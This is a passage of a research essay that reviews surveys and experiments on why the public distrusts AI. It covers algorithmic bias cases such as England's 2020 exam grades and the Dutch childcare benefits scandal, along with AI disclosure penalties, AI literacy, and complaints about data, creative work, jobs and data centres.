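Surveys and experiments show little of how people reason about bias. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 8.4% on interviews.

Some critics distrust AI because its makers present it as neutral. People may suspect a manager who turns down every female applicant, but a computer's score looks like a fact. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) argues that AI systems reproduce existing inequality, and that people often accept biased results uncritically because makers market the systems as objective. The nine people interviewed for this dissertation said that technical corrections alone could not make a system fair, and many described weak enforcement of ethical standards at work. All nine work in AI, so their views may not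 be typical of the public's.

The experiments give this worry some support. In the first, participants rated the objectivity of an algorithm that discriminated at 51 out of 100, and that of a person who did the same thing at 25. *Blaming Humans and Machines* also cites earlier work in which people became more likely to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm had made an unfair decision. Bigman and colleagues tested for one such effect and did not find it. Participants were no more likely to agree that men are better at maths when an algorithm had marked women down than when a person had.

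An expert interviewed by Pew called it a misconception that a "malicious computer scientist" puts racism into AI, and said the bias comes from data collected without enough knowledge of its sources. This is probably right about most systems, but it also leaves people without a culprit, which they seem to need in order to get angry.

Talukdar and Salmani surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university who use AI and found that awareness of bias and distrust often go together. In the survey, 89% agreed that AI can be biased, only 19% trusted it to make ethical decisions, and 16% were comfortable with its use in hiring. Low trust is what one would expect from people who think a system is biased, though the paper treats the combination as a paradox. The figures cannot show that perceived bias causes distrust. Someone might refuse to let AI make ethical decisions even if it were unbiased, and the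 paper does not check whether the students who saw the most bias also trusted AI the least. The sample was small and 71% male, and 15 of the students failed an attention check.

The students' own experiences were less clear-cut than their opinions. About 41% said they had encountered bias from an AI system, and 37% weren't sure. One asked ChatGPT about acne and got an answer that assumed he was a Black man, though he had never mentioned his race. Most bias is much harder to spot, and two government systems show how much this can matter.

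### England's exam grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-levels (the exams that decide university places) marked A or A* from about a quarter to well over a third, so Ofqual used a statistical model to bring the results into line with earlier years.

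The model started from the grades that a school's pupils had achieved in a subject over the previous three years, then adjusted them for how well the current class had done in earlier exams. This produced a quota for each grade, and the model assigned pupils to the quotas in rank order. If a class of 20 was due two As, the pupil ranked third would get a B at best, however good she was and whatever her teacher had predicted. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the model was unreliable for them, and private schools had more of these classes.

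Pupils received their results on 13 August, and about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had submitted. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, the most common type of state school. Ofqual's analysis found no evidence that the model had introduced bias. But Ofqual checked whether gaps between groups were wider than in previous years, so a model that reproduced old inequalities would have passed. The analysis also could not address the pupils' main complaint, which was that the model had judged them by the results of other people who had attended their school.

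Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, and campaigners prepared legal challenges. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave way and awarded each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The head of Ofqual resigned the following week.

Public anger, backed by the threat of lawsuits, ended the system four days after the results came out. No court had ruled, and nobody had found a new error in that time. The system ended so quickly partly because hundreds of thousands of families received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what teachers had expected. The remedy was also easy to accept because it lowered nobody's grade. The model was a fairly simple formula, not a modern AI system, but pupils could have made the same complaint about either.

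### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaims the money if they were not entitled to it. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

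A check could ruin a family because, under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of the cost, might have to repay a whole year's allowance. Many parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry later dealt with an estimated 26,000 parents whom the authority had wrongly treated as fraudsters since the mid-2000s, many of them from migrant families. The model caused only some of this harm. Much of it came from the repayment rule, and officials launched some of the harshest fraud investigations themselves.

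The parents could not distrust the model because they had never heard of it. Each family received its own demand, with no sign that thousands of others were receiving them too. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed a pattern among her clients, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists and members of parliament then spent years forcing the release of documents.

The authority stopped using nationality to score applicants in October 2018, as this scrutiny grew but before any court or regulator had ruled on the practice. A year later, the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which it had upheld for years. In July 2020, the data protection regulator found that the use of nationality itself had been unlawful and discriminatory, a finding that did not depend on comparing error rates between groups. The government resigned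 over the scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later.

Mass distrust therefore came after the most important changes, and people distrusted the tax authority and the state at least as much as the software. That distrust may have had more effect on later reforms, when the Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms and had its data protection regulator coordinate their oversight. People in other countries could easily be just as late to discover such problems. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, only 18% of UK adults had heard that AI can help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, while 93% had heard of driverless cars.

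## Does secrecy make people distrust AI, and does disclosure help?

People who call AI opaque may have any of three problems in mind. The first is that organizations use AI without telling the people it affects. The parents in the Dutch scandal, for example, could not object to a model they had never heard of. The second is that companies withhold facts about their systems, such as what data went into them. The third is that some systems are so complicated that nobody, including the people who built them, can fully explain how they reach an answer. Disclosure can address the first two problems but not the third.

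### Unexplained, withheld and unannounced

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known AI systems that nobody can fully explain. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) describes how training condenses an enormous amount of text into a mathematical summary of which words tend to appear together. The chatbot uses this summary to predict one word after another, with a little randomness in each choice. Engineers know this procedure in detail but usually can't say why a model gave a particular answer.

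AI companies choose to withhold some information about their training data. Carson and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose exactly which data it used to train ChatGPT, and that Google describes some of the training data for its Gemini models only as "publicly available code". They argue that companies withhold this information partly to avoid liability, since a company that published everything could face lawsuits over copyright or discrimination.

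Polls show most clearly that people dislike undisclosed use of AI. In March 2026, 76% of US adults told Quinnipiac University that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, little changed from 73% a year earlier. Another 12% said businesses were doing enough. For AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements, 45% wanted the federal government to require disclosure and another 38% wanted a ban.

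There is less evidence on the other two problems. The share of Americans who said that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose by ten percentage points in a year, but the question did not mention secrecy. The poll's closest question to the problem of systems that nobody can explain was about medical scans. If an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading them, 3% of people would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% would want both. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac took this as a sign of distrust, which may be right, though patients who trust their doctors also ask for second opinions.

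Complaints about secrecy seem to go with distrust of AI companies rather than distrust of what their products say. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that businesses are not transparent enough (84% to 67%), but almost equal shares said they could hardly ever trust information from AI (28% and 29%). College graduates were more likely than other people to complain about secrecy (81% to 74%), but far less likely to say they could hardly ever trust AI's information (19% to 32%). Both Democrats and graduates were more likely to say that AI's leaders do not represent them. Secrecy may not be the cause of distrust in companies, because people who already distrust a company tend to assume that it is hiding something.

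### Explanations, references and warnings

If secrecy causes distrust, explaining how a system works should reduce it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. Participants read answers to nine search questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI-generated search summaries, but the researchers told some participants that they were ordinary search results. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answers were.

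On average, people trusted the same answer less when they thought AI had produced it, although the evidence for this weakened under a further statistical check. They were also less willing to share the answer with a friend, and that result held up under the check.

The researchers then added various features to the AI answers:

| Feature added to an AI answer | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|
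| Google's description of how AI search works, with its pros and cons | None |
| References with links | Higher, and by as much when the links were broken or invented |
| Colours marking which passages the model was more or less sure of | Lower |
| A low share of users who found the answer helpful, compared with a high share | Lower |

The explanation did make people without a college degree, and people who had never used generative AI, more willing to share the answers. But it came from a company with a product to promote. The company gave a general description, assuring readers that using "high quality web results" reduces errors, and did not explain why the system had given a particular answer.

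A more specific explanation may work better. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which people refused a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they learned what the algorithm was meant to achieve. That doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it more. A bank can give this kind of explanation even if nobody fully understands its loan model, because it knows what it wants the model to do.

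Even when a company explains its software, people who doubt its promises have little reason to believe the explanation. *Transparency without trust*, by the German market research institute NIM, reports that only 21% of respondents trusted AI companies and their promises.

### Does it help to keep a human involved?

Organisations often reassure people that a human is still in charge, and many people want this. Besides the 81% who wanted both a human and AI to read their scans, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they would be unwilling to have a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

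Experiments are less encouraging. In a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues, quoted in Glessmer (2025), participants rated AI-generated answers at least as highly as doctors' answers, but placed more trust in answers that carried a doctor's name. Labeling an answer as coming from a doctor with help from AI did not significantly improve its ratings.

One possible reason is that people see "a doctor with AI" as a doctor who did less of the work. Experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona support this idea.

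### The cost of admitting it

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared trust in people and firms that disclosed using AI with trust in those that did not. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less. Other tasks included writing job applications and routine emails and estimating tax refunds, and the participants included legal analysts and hiring managers.

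This fall in trust, the disclosure penalty, occurred even when the person said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work. Trust fell less among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among those who used AI often.

The penalty also seems to reflect more than distrust of AI. Glessmer quotes the paper's finding that people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. If people were only worried about AI making mistakes, they should trust a person using AI more, because the person could catch some of them.

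Other researchers had found a similar effect earlier. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes 2022 experiments in which people trusted news less when they learned that AI had written it.

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure lowers trust because it makes people seem less legitimate, meaning that they seem not to be behaving properly for someone in their role. Students expect a professor to read their essays. A professor who admits to using AI to grade them may gain some trust by being honest, but loses more by breaking that expectation.

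In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to find out what people object to by asking 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate. They objected that the practice was unusual, that she was avoiding work ("taking the easy route"), and that it was insincere. The questions had steered them towards these three topics, so the answers can't show how often people would raise them unprompted.

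The researchers then asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague. Everyone read the same dismissal letter. Half then saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 15% lower with disclosure (2.38 versus 2.81), close to the earlier results. People who learned about ChatGPT also considered the director less committed and less authentic, and the director's methods less typical. These opinions statistically accounted for the loss of trust. But the experiment was small, and admitting to using a chatbot is probably more damaging for a dismissal letter than for most other writing.

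A more general problem with this design is that people who saw the loading symbol had no reason to suspect that AI was involved. The comparison therefore measures how people react when they find out about AI use, which may have little to do with honesty. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, in which the two researchers summarise their 2025 paper, partly addresses this by reporting that the penalty also appeared when people already knew about the AI.

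### Getting caught is worse

The 2025 experiments also tested what happens when a third party reveals that someone used AI, for example after running the work through detection software. Trust fell further than it did after a voluntary admission. This is probably the best evidence that secrecy itself causes distrust. People learn about the AI use in both cases, so the extra loss of trust comes from the person not having told them, and it occurs only if someone discovers the secrecy.

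University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), by the same two researchers, suggests that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. That depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by admitting AI use and 40% if someone else exposed it (the second figure is invented). Staying silent would then lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, so a designer who cares only about the client's trust would often keep quiet.

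This is a problem for rules that require disclosure, because without enforcement they penalize only the people who honestly comply. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend strict enforcement. Their earlier paper proposed using AI detectors, which Glessmer considers questionable. People wrongly flagged by a detector would suffer the largest loss of trust even though they had done nothing wrong.

Enforcement might matter less if the penalty shrinks as AI use becomes common, which should happen if people object mainly because using AI is unusual. The researchers think this is possible but uncertain, and frequent users were just as harsh, which counts against it. Those users may have still expected other people not to use AI.

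### Does knowing more about AI help?

Many people assume that distrust of AI comes from ignorance and that education would cure it. When Tully and colleagues surveyed 301 people online, 64% said that people who know more about AI want to use it more. They also asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company whether they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI or at those who knew less, and all 36 chose the customers who knew more.

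Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were generally more inclined to use it. They measured knowledge with quizzes of 17 or 25 questions, whereas many earlier studies had relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. In one study, undergraduates with low scores were keener to use AI for their assignments. In another, people with low scores reported having used it more over the previous six months.

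The proposed reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Somebody who hears that AI can predict how funny a joke is may be amazed that a machine has a sense of humour, unless they know about pattern matching, which makes it less amazing. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, the relationship reversed and people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

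People with lower scores were more inclined to use AI, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical and feared it more. The study is therefore about adoption more than trust, and it doesn't show that people who know less about AI trust it more. It also didn't teach anyone about AI and then measure the effect, so the warning that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal is plausible but untested.

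Surveys usually find that trust in AI's answers rises with education. The Quinnipiac poll found this gap, and Li and Aral found that college graduates, frequent users and people who had worked in technology all trusted AI search results more than other people did. These findings are compatible with those of Tully and colleagues, because having a degree is not the same as knowing about AI, and graduates more often have jobs in which AI is useful. Among employed Americans, 50% of graduates and 22% of other workers told Quinnipiac that they used AI at work.

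The same poll shows why it is too simple to ask whether knowledge increases trust:

| How much people say they know about AI | Can trust its information most or almost all of the time | Very concerned about AI | Say AI's leaders do not represent their interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 25% | 50% | 64% |
| A good amount | 26% | 39% | 55% |
| Just some | 19% | 35% | 43% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 31% | 29% |

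People who say they know more about AI are more likely to trust what it tells them, but they are also more worried about it and more suspicious of the people in charge. Part of the difference in suspicion arises because people who say they know little are more likely to say they can't judge (69% of those who know hardly anything, against 27% of those who know a great deal). These self-ratings can be badly wrong, but the pattern makes sense, because someone can learn from experience that a chatbot is usually right about recipes and learn from the news that its maker is fighting regulation.

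### News about AI and news about other science

A randomised experiment comes closer to showing whether information changes trust. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) used the Understanding America Study, an online panel with a probability sample of US adults. In spring 2024, 1,491 members each read three short news excerpts, one each about language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about AI in all three, and half read about other science. After each excerpt, participants rated how much they trusted the advance it described.

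| Subject | AI news | Other science news | How much lower trust in the AI advance was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | Babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 standard deviations |

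The researchers conclude that people trust AI advances less than other scientific advances, but the paired stories also differ in other ways. Readers may well disapprove of a chatbot companion, which is a commercial product, but there isn't much to disapprove of in a discovery about the role of brain chemistry in love. The language stories have the same problem. Only the medical stories compare two technologies with a similar purpose, and they showed the smallest gap in trust. That gap means about 59% of people who read about the mRNA treatment trusted it more than the average reader trusted the algorithm. Almost all of it came from women, as men trusted the two advances about equally.

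Everyone in the experiment read some news, so it can't show whether learning about AI lowers trust in it. It does offer some evidence on whether people distrust AI because they don't understand it. Participants rated how well they understood each advance, how much it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and excited it made them. Differences in understanding accounted for about 7% of the trust gap in language, 1% in medicine and 10% in relationships. In medicine, the most important factor was that people found the AI advance less exciting. Participants' prior knowledge of AI or science made no difference.

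The researchers suggest in their Brookings article that better communication, including more transparency, could increase trust. Their results give more support to telling people what an AI system is good for than to explaining how it works. Even that is uncertain, because the experiment did not vary understanding or excitement separately, and people may get excited about advances they already trust.

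### When less trust is better

In these experiments, transparency raised trust when it reassured people, for example with a source or the approval of other users. It lowered trust when it revealed uncertainty or less human effort than people had expected. In an experiment with 304 people, *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* likewise found that disclosing AI use in an advertisement made viewers more alert to the fact that it was meant to persuade them.

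However, raising trust is not always a good aim. Suppose a reader rates their trust in two AI answers, one right and one wrong, at 50 out of 100. If adding references raises both ratings to 60, the reader is more trusting but no better at telling which answer is right. Li and Aral's fake references had this effect. Their participants also spent less time evaluating AI answers when they trusted them more, which would make wrong answers harder to catch.

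To trust AI answers appropriately, users need information that helps them tell good answers from bad ones. Marking the passages a model is unsure of could provide this, if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Li and Aral found that coloured markings reduced trust less when they showed high as well as low confidence, so readers were paying some attention to their meaning. A company that judged the feature only by its effect on trust would remove it, even if it helped readers avoid mistakes. Carson and colleagues recommend "hopeful skepticism" towards generative AI because users have to do much of the checking themselves.

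The disclosure penalty is harder to judge by this standard. If AI marks essays as well as a professor does, students who trust the marks less after learning that AI gave them are making a mistake. But people also care about more than the quality of the work, such as whether somebody took the trouble to do it. Although the dismissal letter had the same wording in both versions, an employee could reasonably think less of a director who had a chatbot write it.

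## Why do people say AI takes more than it gives?

An accurate, unbiased and openly disclosed AI system can still anger people who think its makers took something to build it and gave too little back. This complaint, called extraction, covers personal data, creative work, jobs and cheap labour, and the electricity, water and land that data centres need. People can make this complaint and still like the product. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 57% said it was bad for society, so at least 7% gave both answers.

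### The idea of extraction

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, argue that companies are appropriating human life through data, much as colonial powers appropriated land. They mean the comparison literally, because colonialism supplied early capitalism with territory and raw materials, and companies now get a new raw material by arranging daily life to produce data constantly, for example by moving friendships and taxi rides onto platforms. On this view, deleting an app achieves little. Reforming a few bad companies would also achieve little, because ordinary businesses such as logistics firms depend on the same data collection.

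In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2022) calls AI a "technology of extraction" that takes minerals from the earth, labour from low-wage workers and data from everyone. According to Horizons, however, Couldry and Mejias told a conference in Zurich that data colonialism does not rest on natural resources or labour. Public complaints about AI are closer to Crawford's view, since many concern jobs and power supplies.

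When a company trains a chatbot on a novelist's book, she loses the chance to refuse or to charge a fee, and she may lose readers if the chatbot competes with her. She still has the book, whereas a settler who takes a field leaves the owner without it. One can therefore object that copying data does not use it up, but that objection doesn't apply to the electricity and water that AI uses.

### Personal data

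Gottfried and colleagues found that most Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, but they may fear hackers rather than the companies that collect the data.

In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began training AI on the public posts, comments and photos of adult users in the European Union. It did not ask for their consent, but they could object. The privacy group noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 German users of Meta's services, and its *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that just 7% wanted Meta to use their data in this way. Another 66% did not, according to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025), and 27% had not heard of the plan. So about one in ten of those who knew about it were in favour.

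The privacy group was considering a lawsuit against Meta, and asking people whether they want a company to use their data encourages anyone who sees no personal benefit to say no. All the respondents were still using Meta's services, but many had little chance to object in time. Only about 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notice, and about the same share of Facebook users remembered the email. The Hamburg data protection authority (2025) warned that a later objection affects only future training, because nobody can currently remove the influence of someone's data from a model already trained on it.

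### What the public thinks about training on creative work

In Britain, 67% of adults think technology companies should pay for the creative content they train AI on, and 9% think they should not, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. Yet CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform* (2026) reports that more British voters support than oppose letting AI learn from publicly available online content, by 14 percentage points overall and by 37 points among people who use AI.

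Both sponsors had a financial interest in the results. Cambridge University Press owns a lot of content that AI companies might pay for, and CCIA represents technology companies. But the results don't contradict each other. Cambridge's poll was about paying "content creators", while CCIA's was about AI learning from websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images, and its summary doesn't mention payment. Someone could reasonably support letting AI companies use a news article and still want them to pay for it.

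People who work on AI are less likely than the public to oppose training on copyrighted work without consent, but most of them still oppose it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and developers. Among the public, 90% opposed training on copyrighted work without the owner's explicit consent and 4% supported it. Among the researchers and developers, 64% opposed it and 31% supported it. Loakman and Lin suggest that AI workers may find it a burden to track down the owners, and that their careers benefit when they can build products faster.

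The 90% figure is probably too high for the general population, because the researchers recruited through university mailing lists, social media and Reddit. A UK government consultation on copyright had a similar problem. TechRadar reports that 88% of roughly 10,000 responses backed requiring explicit permission, but copyright owners are far more likely than others to answer such a consultation.

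### Consent, credit and pay

Creative workers often sum up their demands as "consent, credit and compensation". These are separate grievances, and a company can address one without addressing the others. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers about companies training AI on their work. All of them wanted to be paid, almost all wanted companies to ask for consent, and only some wanted credit.

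Credit was the least popular partly because it can make people feel responsible for what others do with AI. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work, and presumably he would not want his name on them. Others thought they weren't famous enough for credit to matter, or that the credit belonged to their employer.

Authors seem to care more about credit than the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed did. Publishers Weekly reports on a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers in the UK. Many were open to AI training on certain conditions, most commonly fair pay (96%), permission (91%) and credit (87%). Authors depend on their names to sell their next books, whereas many of those interviewees were employees whose names never appear on their work.

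Meaningful consent is hard to give when someone else holds the power. Programmers told Kyi and colleagues that they could not really stop their employer from using their code. Consent can also become outdated. One engineer was comfortable with AI learning from his code because the tools were still weak, but would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job. Asking for his consent only once, at the start of a contract, would not protect him if that happened.

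Some people would refuse to let AI companies train on their work even if the pay were good. A product designer who did not mind companies training AI on the work he did for his employer said he would be "mad" if they used his personal projects to make a profit. Most of the fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled writers, would prefer to refuse consent altogether because their objections go beyond money.

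Creators also disagree about what fair pay would be. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports that, of about 250 artists, about a third chose a flat fee or a share of revenue, 22% wanted no money so long as nobody used their work for profit, and 20% would donate it freely. But 81% said that companies should have to disclose in detail which images they train on. Without disclosure, creators can hardly ask for consent, credit or pay. In the UK survey, 77% of authors did not know whether AI companies had used their work.

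About 61% of these artists considered AI a threat to art workers, but 46% considered AI art models a positive development in art, so at least some held both views.

Performers also object that AI can copy their faces and voices as well as their past work. Crediting them would do little to make up for work lost to a replica. The US actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over digital replicas, and won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent and pay them before using one.

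### Jobs, profits and cheap labour

The complaint about jobs is partly that the people who lose work won't share in the profits. In Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,533 US adults in the workforce, in which 51% expected business owners and executives to get all or most of the benefits of AI at work and only 6% expected workers to. Groundwork Collaborative is a progressive think tank, but a poll with a different sponsor found similar doubts. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought it unlikely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone.

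Young Americans have turned against AI, but this does not seem to be because they expect its gains to be shared unfairly. In the same YouGov (2026) poll, 45% of adults under 30 thought everyone was likely to gain, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

Republicans and Democrats agree more about the risk of job losses from AI than about the risk of inequality. In the ABC News poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality. Answers about inequality were similar across income groups. Low-income workers do worry more about their own prospects, however. In an Edelman survey reported by ASIS International, 54% of them felt that AI would leave them behind, compared with 31% of high-income workers.

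Many people want companies to share the gains from AI. JUST Capital found that 65% of Americans thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Gizmodo reported on another poll in which 55% said that companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. That statement combines two proposals, so it's unclear how many people support each.

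It is hard to check whether AI has taken more jobs than it has created. The Washington Times (2026) cites a think tank's count of about 12,700 jobs lost to AI and 119,900 created through data centres. But construction jobs are easier to count than the jobs lost when a company stops hiring junior staff because of AI, which it doesn't have to announce. The new jobs also require different skills, so a laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

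Crawford emphasises data labelling, in which AI companies pay people, often through contractors in poorer countries, to sort and rate text and images so that models can learn from their judgements. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer. The low pay is good evidence for the complaint that AI is extractive, but weak evidence of why the public distrusts AI, since pollsters rarely ask about labellers.

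### What Americans think of data centres

Data centres are warehouses full of computers that train and run AI, among other things. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* surveyed 8,512 US adults in January 2026:

| Effect of data centres on | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 4% | 39% | 14% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 38% | 10% | 21% |
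| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% | 17% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% | 12% | 27% |

The remaining quarter of respondents had heard nothing about data centres. Without them, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rises to 53%. More people saw good than harm for local jobs and taxes, so they seem to judge the environmental effects of data centres separately from the economic ones.

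Americans who had heard a lot about data centres were more negative about them than those who had heard a little. For example, 67% of those who had heard a lot thought the effect on home energy costs was mostly bad, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Learning more may turn people against data centres, but people already angry about a local project also have more reason to read about them. Among adults under 30, 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, twice the share among people aged 65 and over.

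Electricity bills may not be the main reason people oppose data centers, though they get the most news coverage. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a poll in which concerns about jobs and growth mattered as much as concerns about prices. Stephen Ansolabehere, the government professor behind the poll, said that quality of life also gets too little attention in public debate.

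People in many other countries are less troubled by AI's environmental harm. The Social Science Research Council summarises a survey of 32 countries in which 49% thought AI's potential benefits outweighed this harm and 39% disagreed. People in Western Europe and English-speaking countries were more likely to disagree.

### Are data centres raising electricity bills?

People are right that energy has become more expensive. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* found that 75% of US adults said their home energy costs had risen in the last few years. According to official data, household electricity prices rose by 27% between 2021 and 2025, while consumer prices overall rose by about 19%, so electricity became roughly 7% more expensive after inflation.

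Among people whose costs had risen, 43% called data centres a major reason. This claim is harder to confirm. Household gas prices rose by almost as much as electricity prices (26%), which suggests that much of the increase had other causes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster. New customers can help to pay for a power grid's large fixed costs.

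However, a new customer can raise everyone's costs if the grid is short of power stations. PJM runs the grid for 13 states, mostly in the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, and for Washington, DC. In 2025, its independent monitor calculated that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of ensuring the region would have enough power for a year. That's about $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. So the complaint is well founded in PJM's region but was probably exaggerated for the country as a whole up to 2024. It may become more accurate elsewhere as data centres use up spare capacity.

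The more favourable belief, that data centres are good for local jobs, may be exaggerated too. According to Particle News, a University of Michigan brief found that most of these jobs are short-lived.

### Water

The complaint about AI's water use looks weak at the national level if only cooling is counted. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres of all kinds used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. The power stations that supplied their electricity used about 12 times as much, so estimates of AI's "water footprint" differ greatly depending on whether they include power generation.

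A national total is also a poor guide to a particular town. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city had gone to court to keep the figure from a newspaper. A resident there could reasonably distrust Google for using so much water and the city for hiding the amount.

### Distrust of AI or distrust of big companies?

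Some of the anger about extraction would probably exist without AI. When Pew asked why home energy costs had risen, the most popular answer by far was that utility companies wanted to make more money, which 64% called a major reason. This shows whom people blame, though it doesn't explain the increase well, since utilities presumably wanted to make money in 2021 too. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Households Strained by Energy Bills* reports a similar top answer from a survey of 2,146 adults.

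Money 105.5's *Many voters blame AI data centers for rising electricity costs* reported a poll in which between 20% and 24% of Republicans, Democrats and independents said that companies were using data centres as an excuse to raise profits. Only about 13% to 17% blamed the data centres themselves. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that most Americans think the country is rigged for the elite, with big corporations and the wealthy playing by their own rules. Anyone who believes this will expect AI companies to take more than they give, even without knowing anything about AI.

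But general distrust of companies doesn't fully explain the complaint. Some designers interviewed by Kyi and colleagues preferred image generators trained on licensed or public-domain pictures, such as Firefly, from the large software company Adobe. If they objected only to big companies, the source of the pictures wouldn't matter to them. Beginners interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) were more willing to use AI tools if the artists whose work was used for training had given permission and been paid. Fan artists hold one another to the same standard. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interviewee compared training on stolen art to "tracing", which means copying another fan's drawing without permission or credit.

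Extraction is therefore probably a separate cause of distrust among people whose own work or water supply is at stake. For most other people, it seems to be largely a new reason to distrust companies they already distrusted. An experiment could test this by describing the same company's chatbot to two groups, telling only one that the company had paid the writers whose work it was trained on, and comparing how much each group trusted the chatbot.

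The two kinds of distrust can also reinforce each other. One artist in the 2026 interviews feared having their work "fed into the AI blender", but said opting out would not help because they did not trust the developers to respect that choice.

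## What do AI-generated images do to trust?

Many AI-generated pictures look like photographs, so they could make people distrust images in general, the people and organisations that publish them, or AI itself. A person can develop one kind of distrust without the others. For example, a reader who stops believing photographs on social media may rely more on her newspaper and think no worse of AI.

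### Suspicion of images in general

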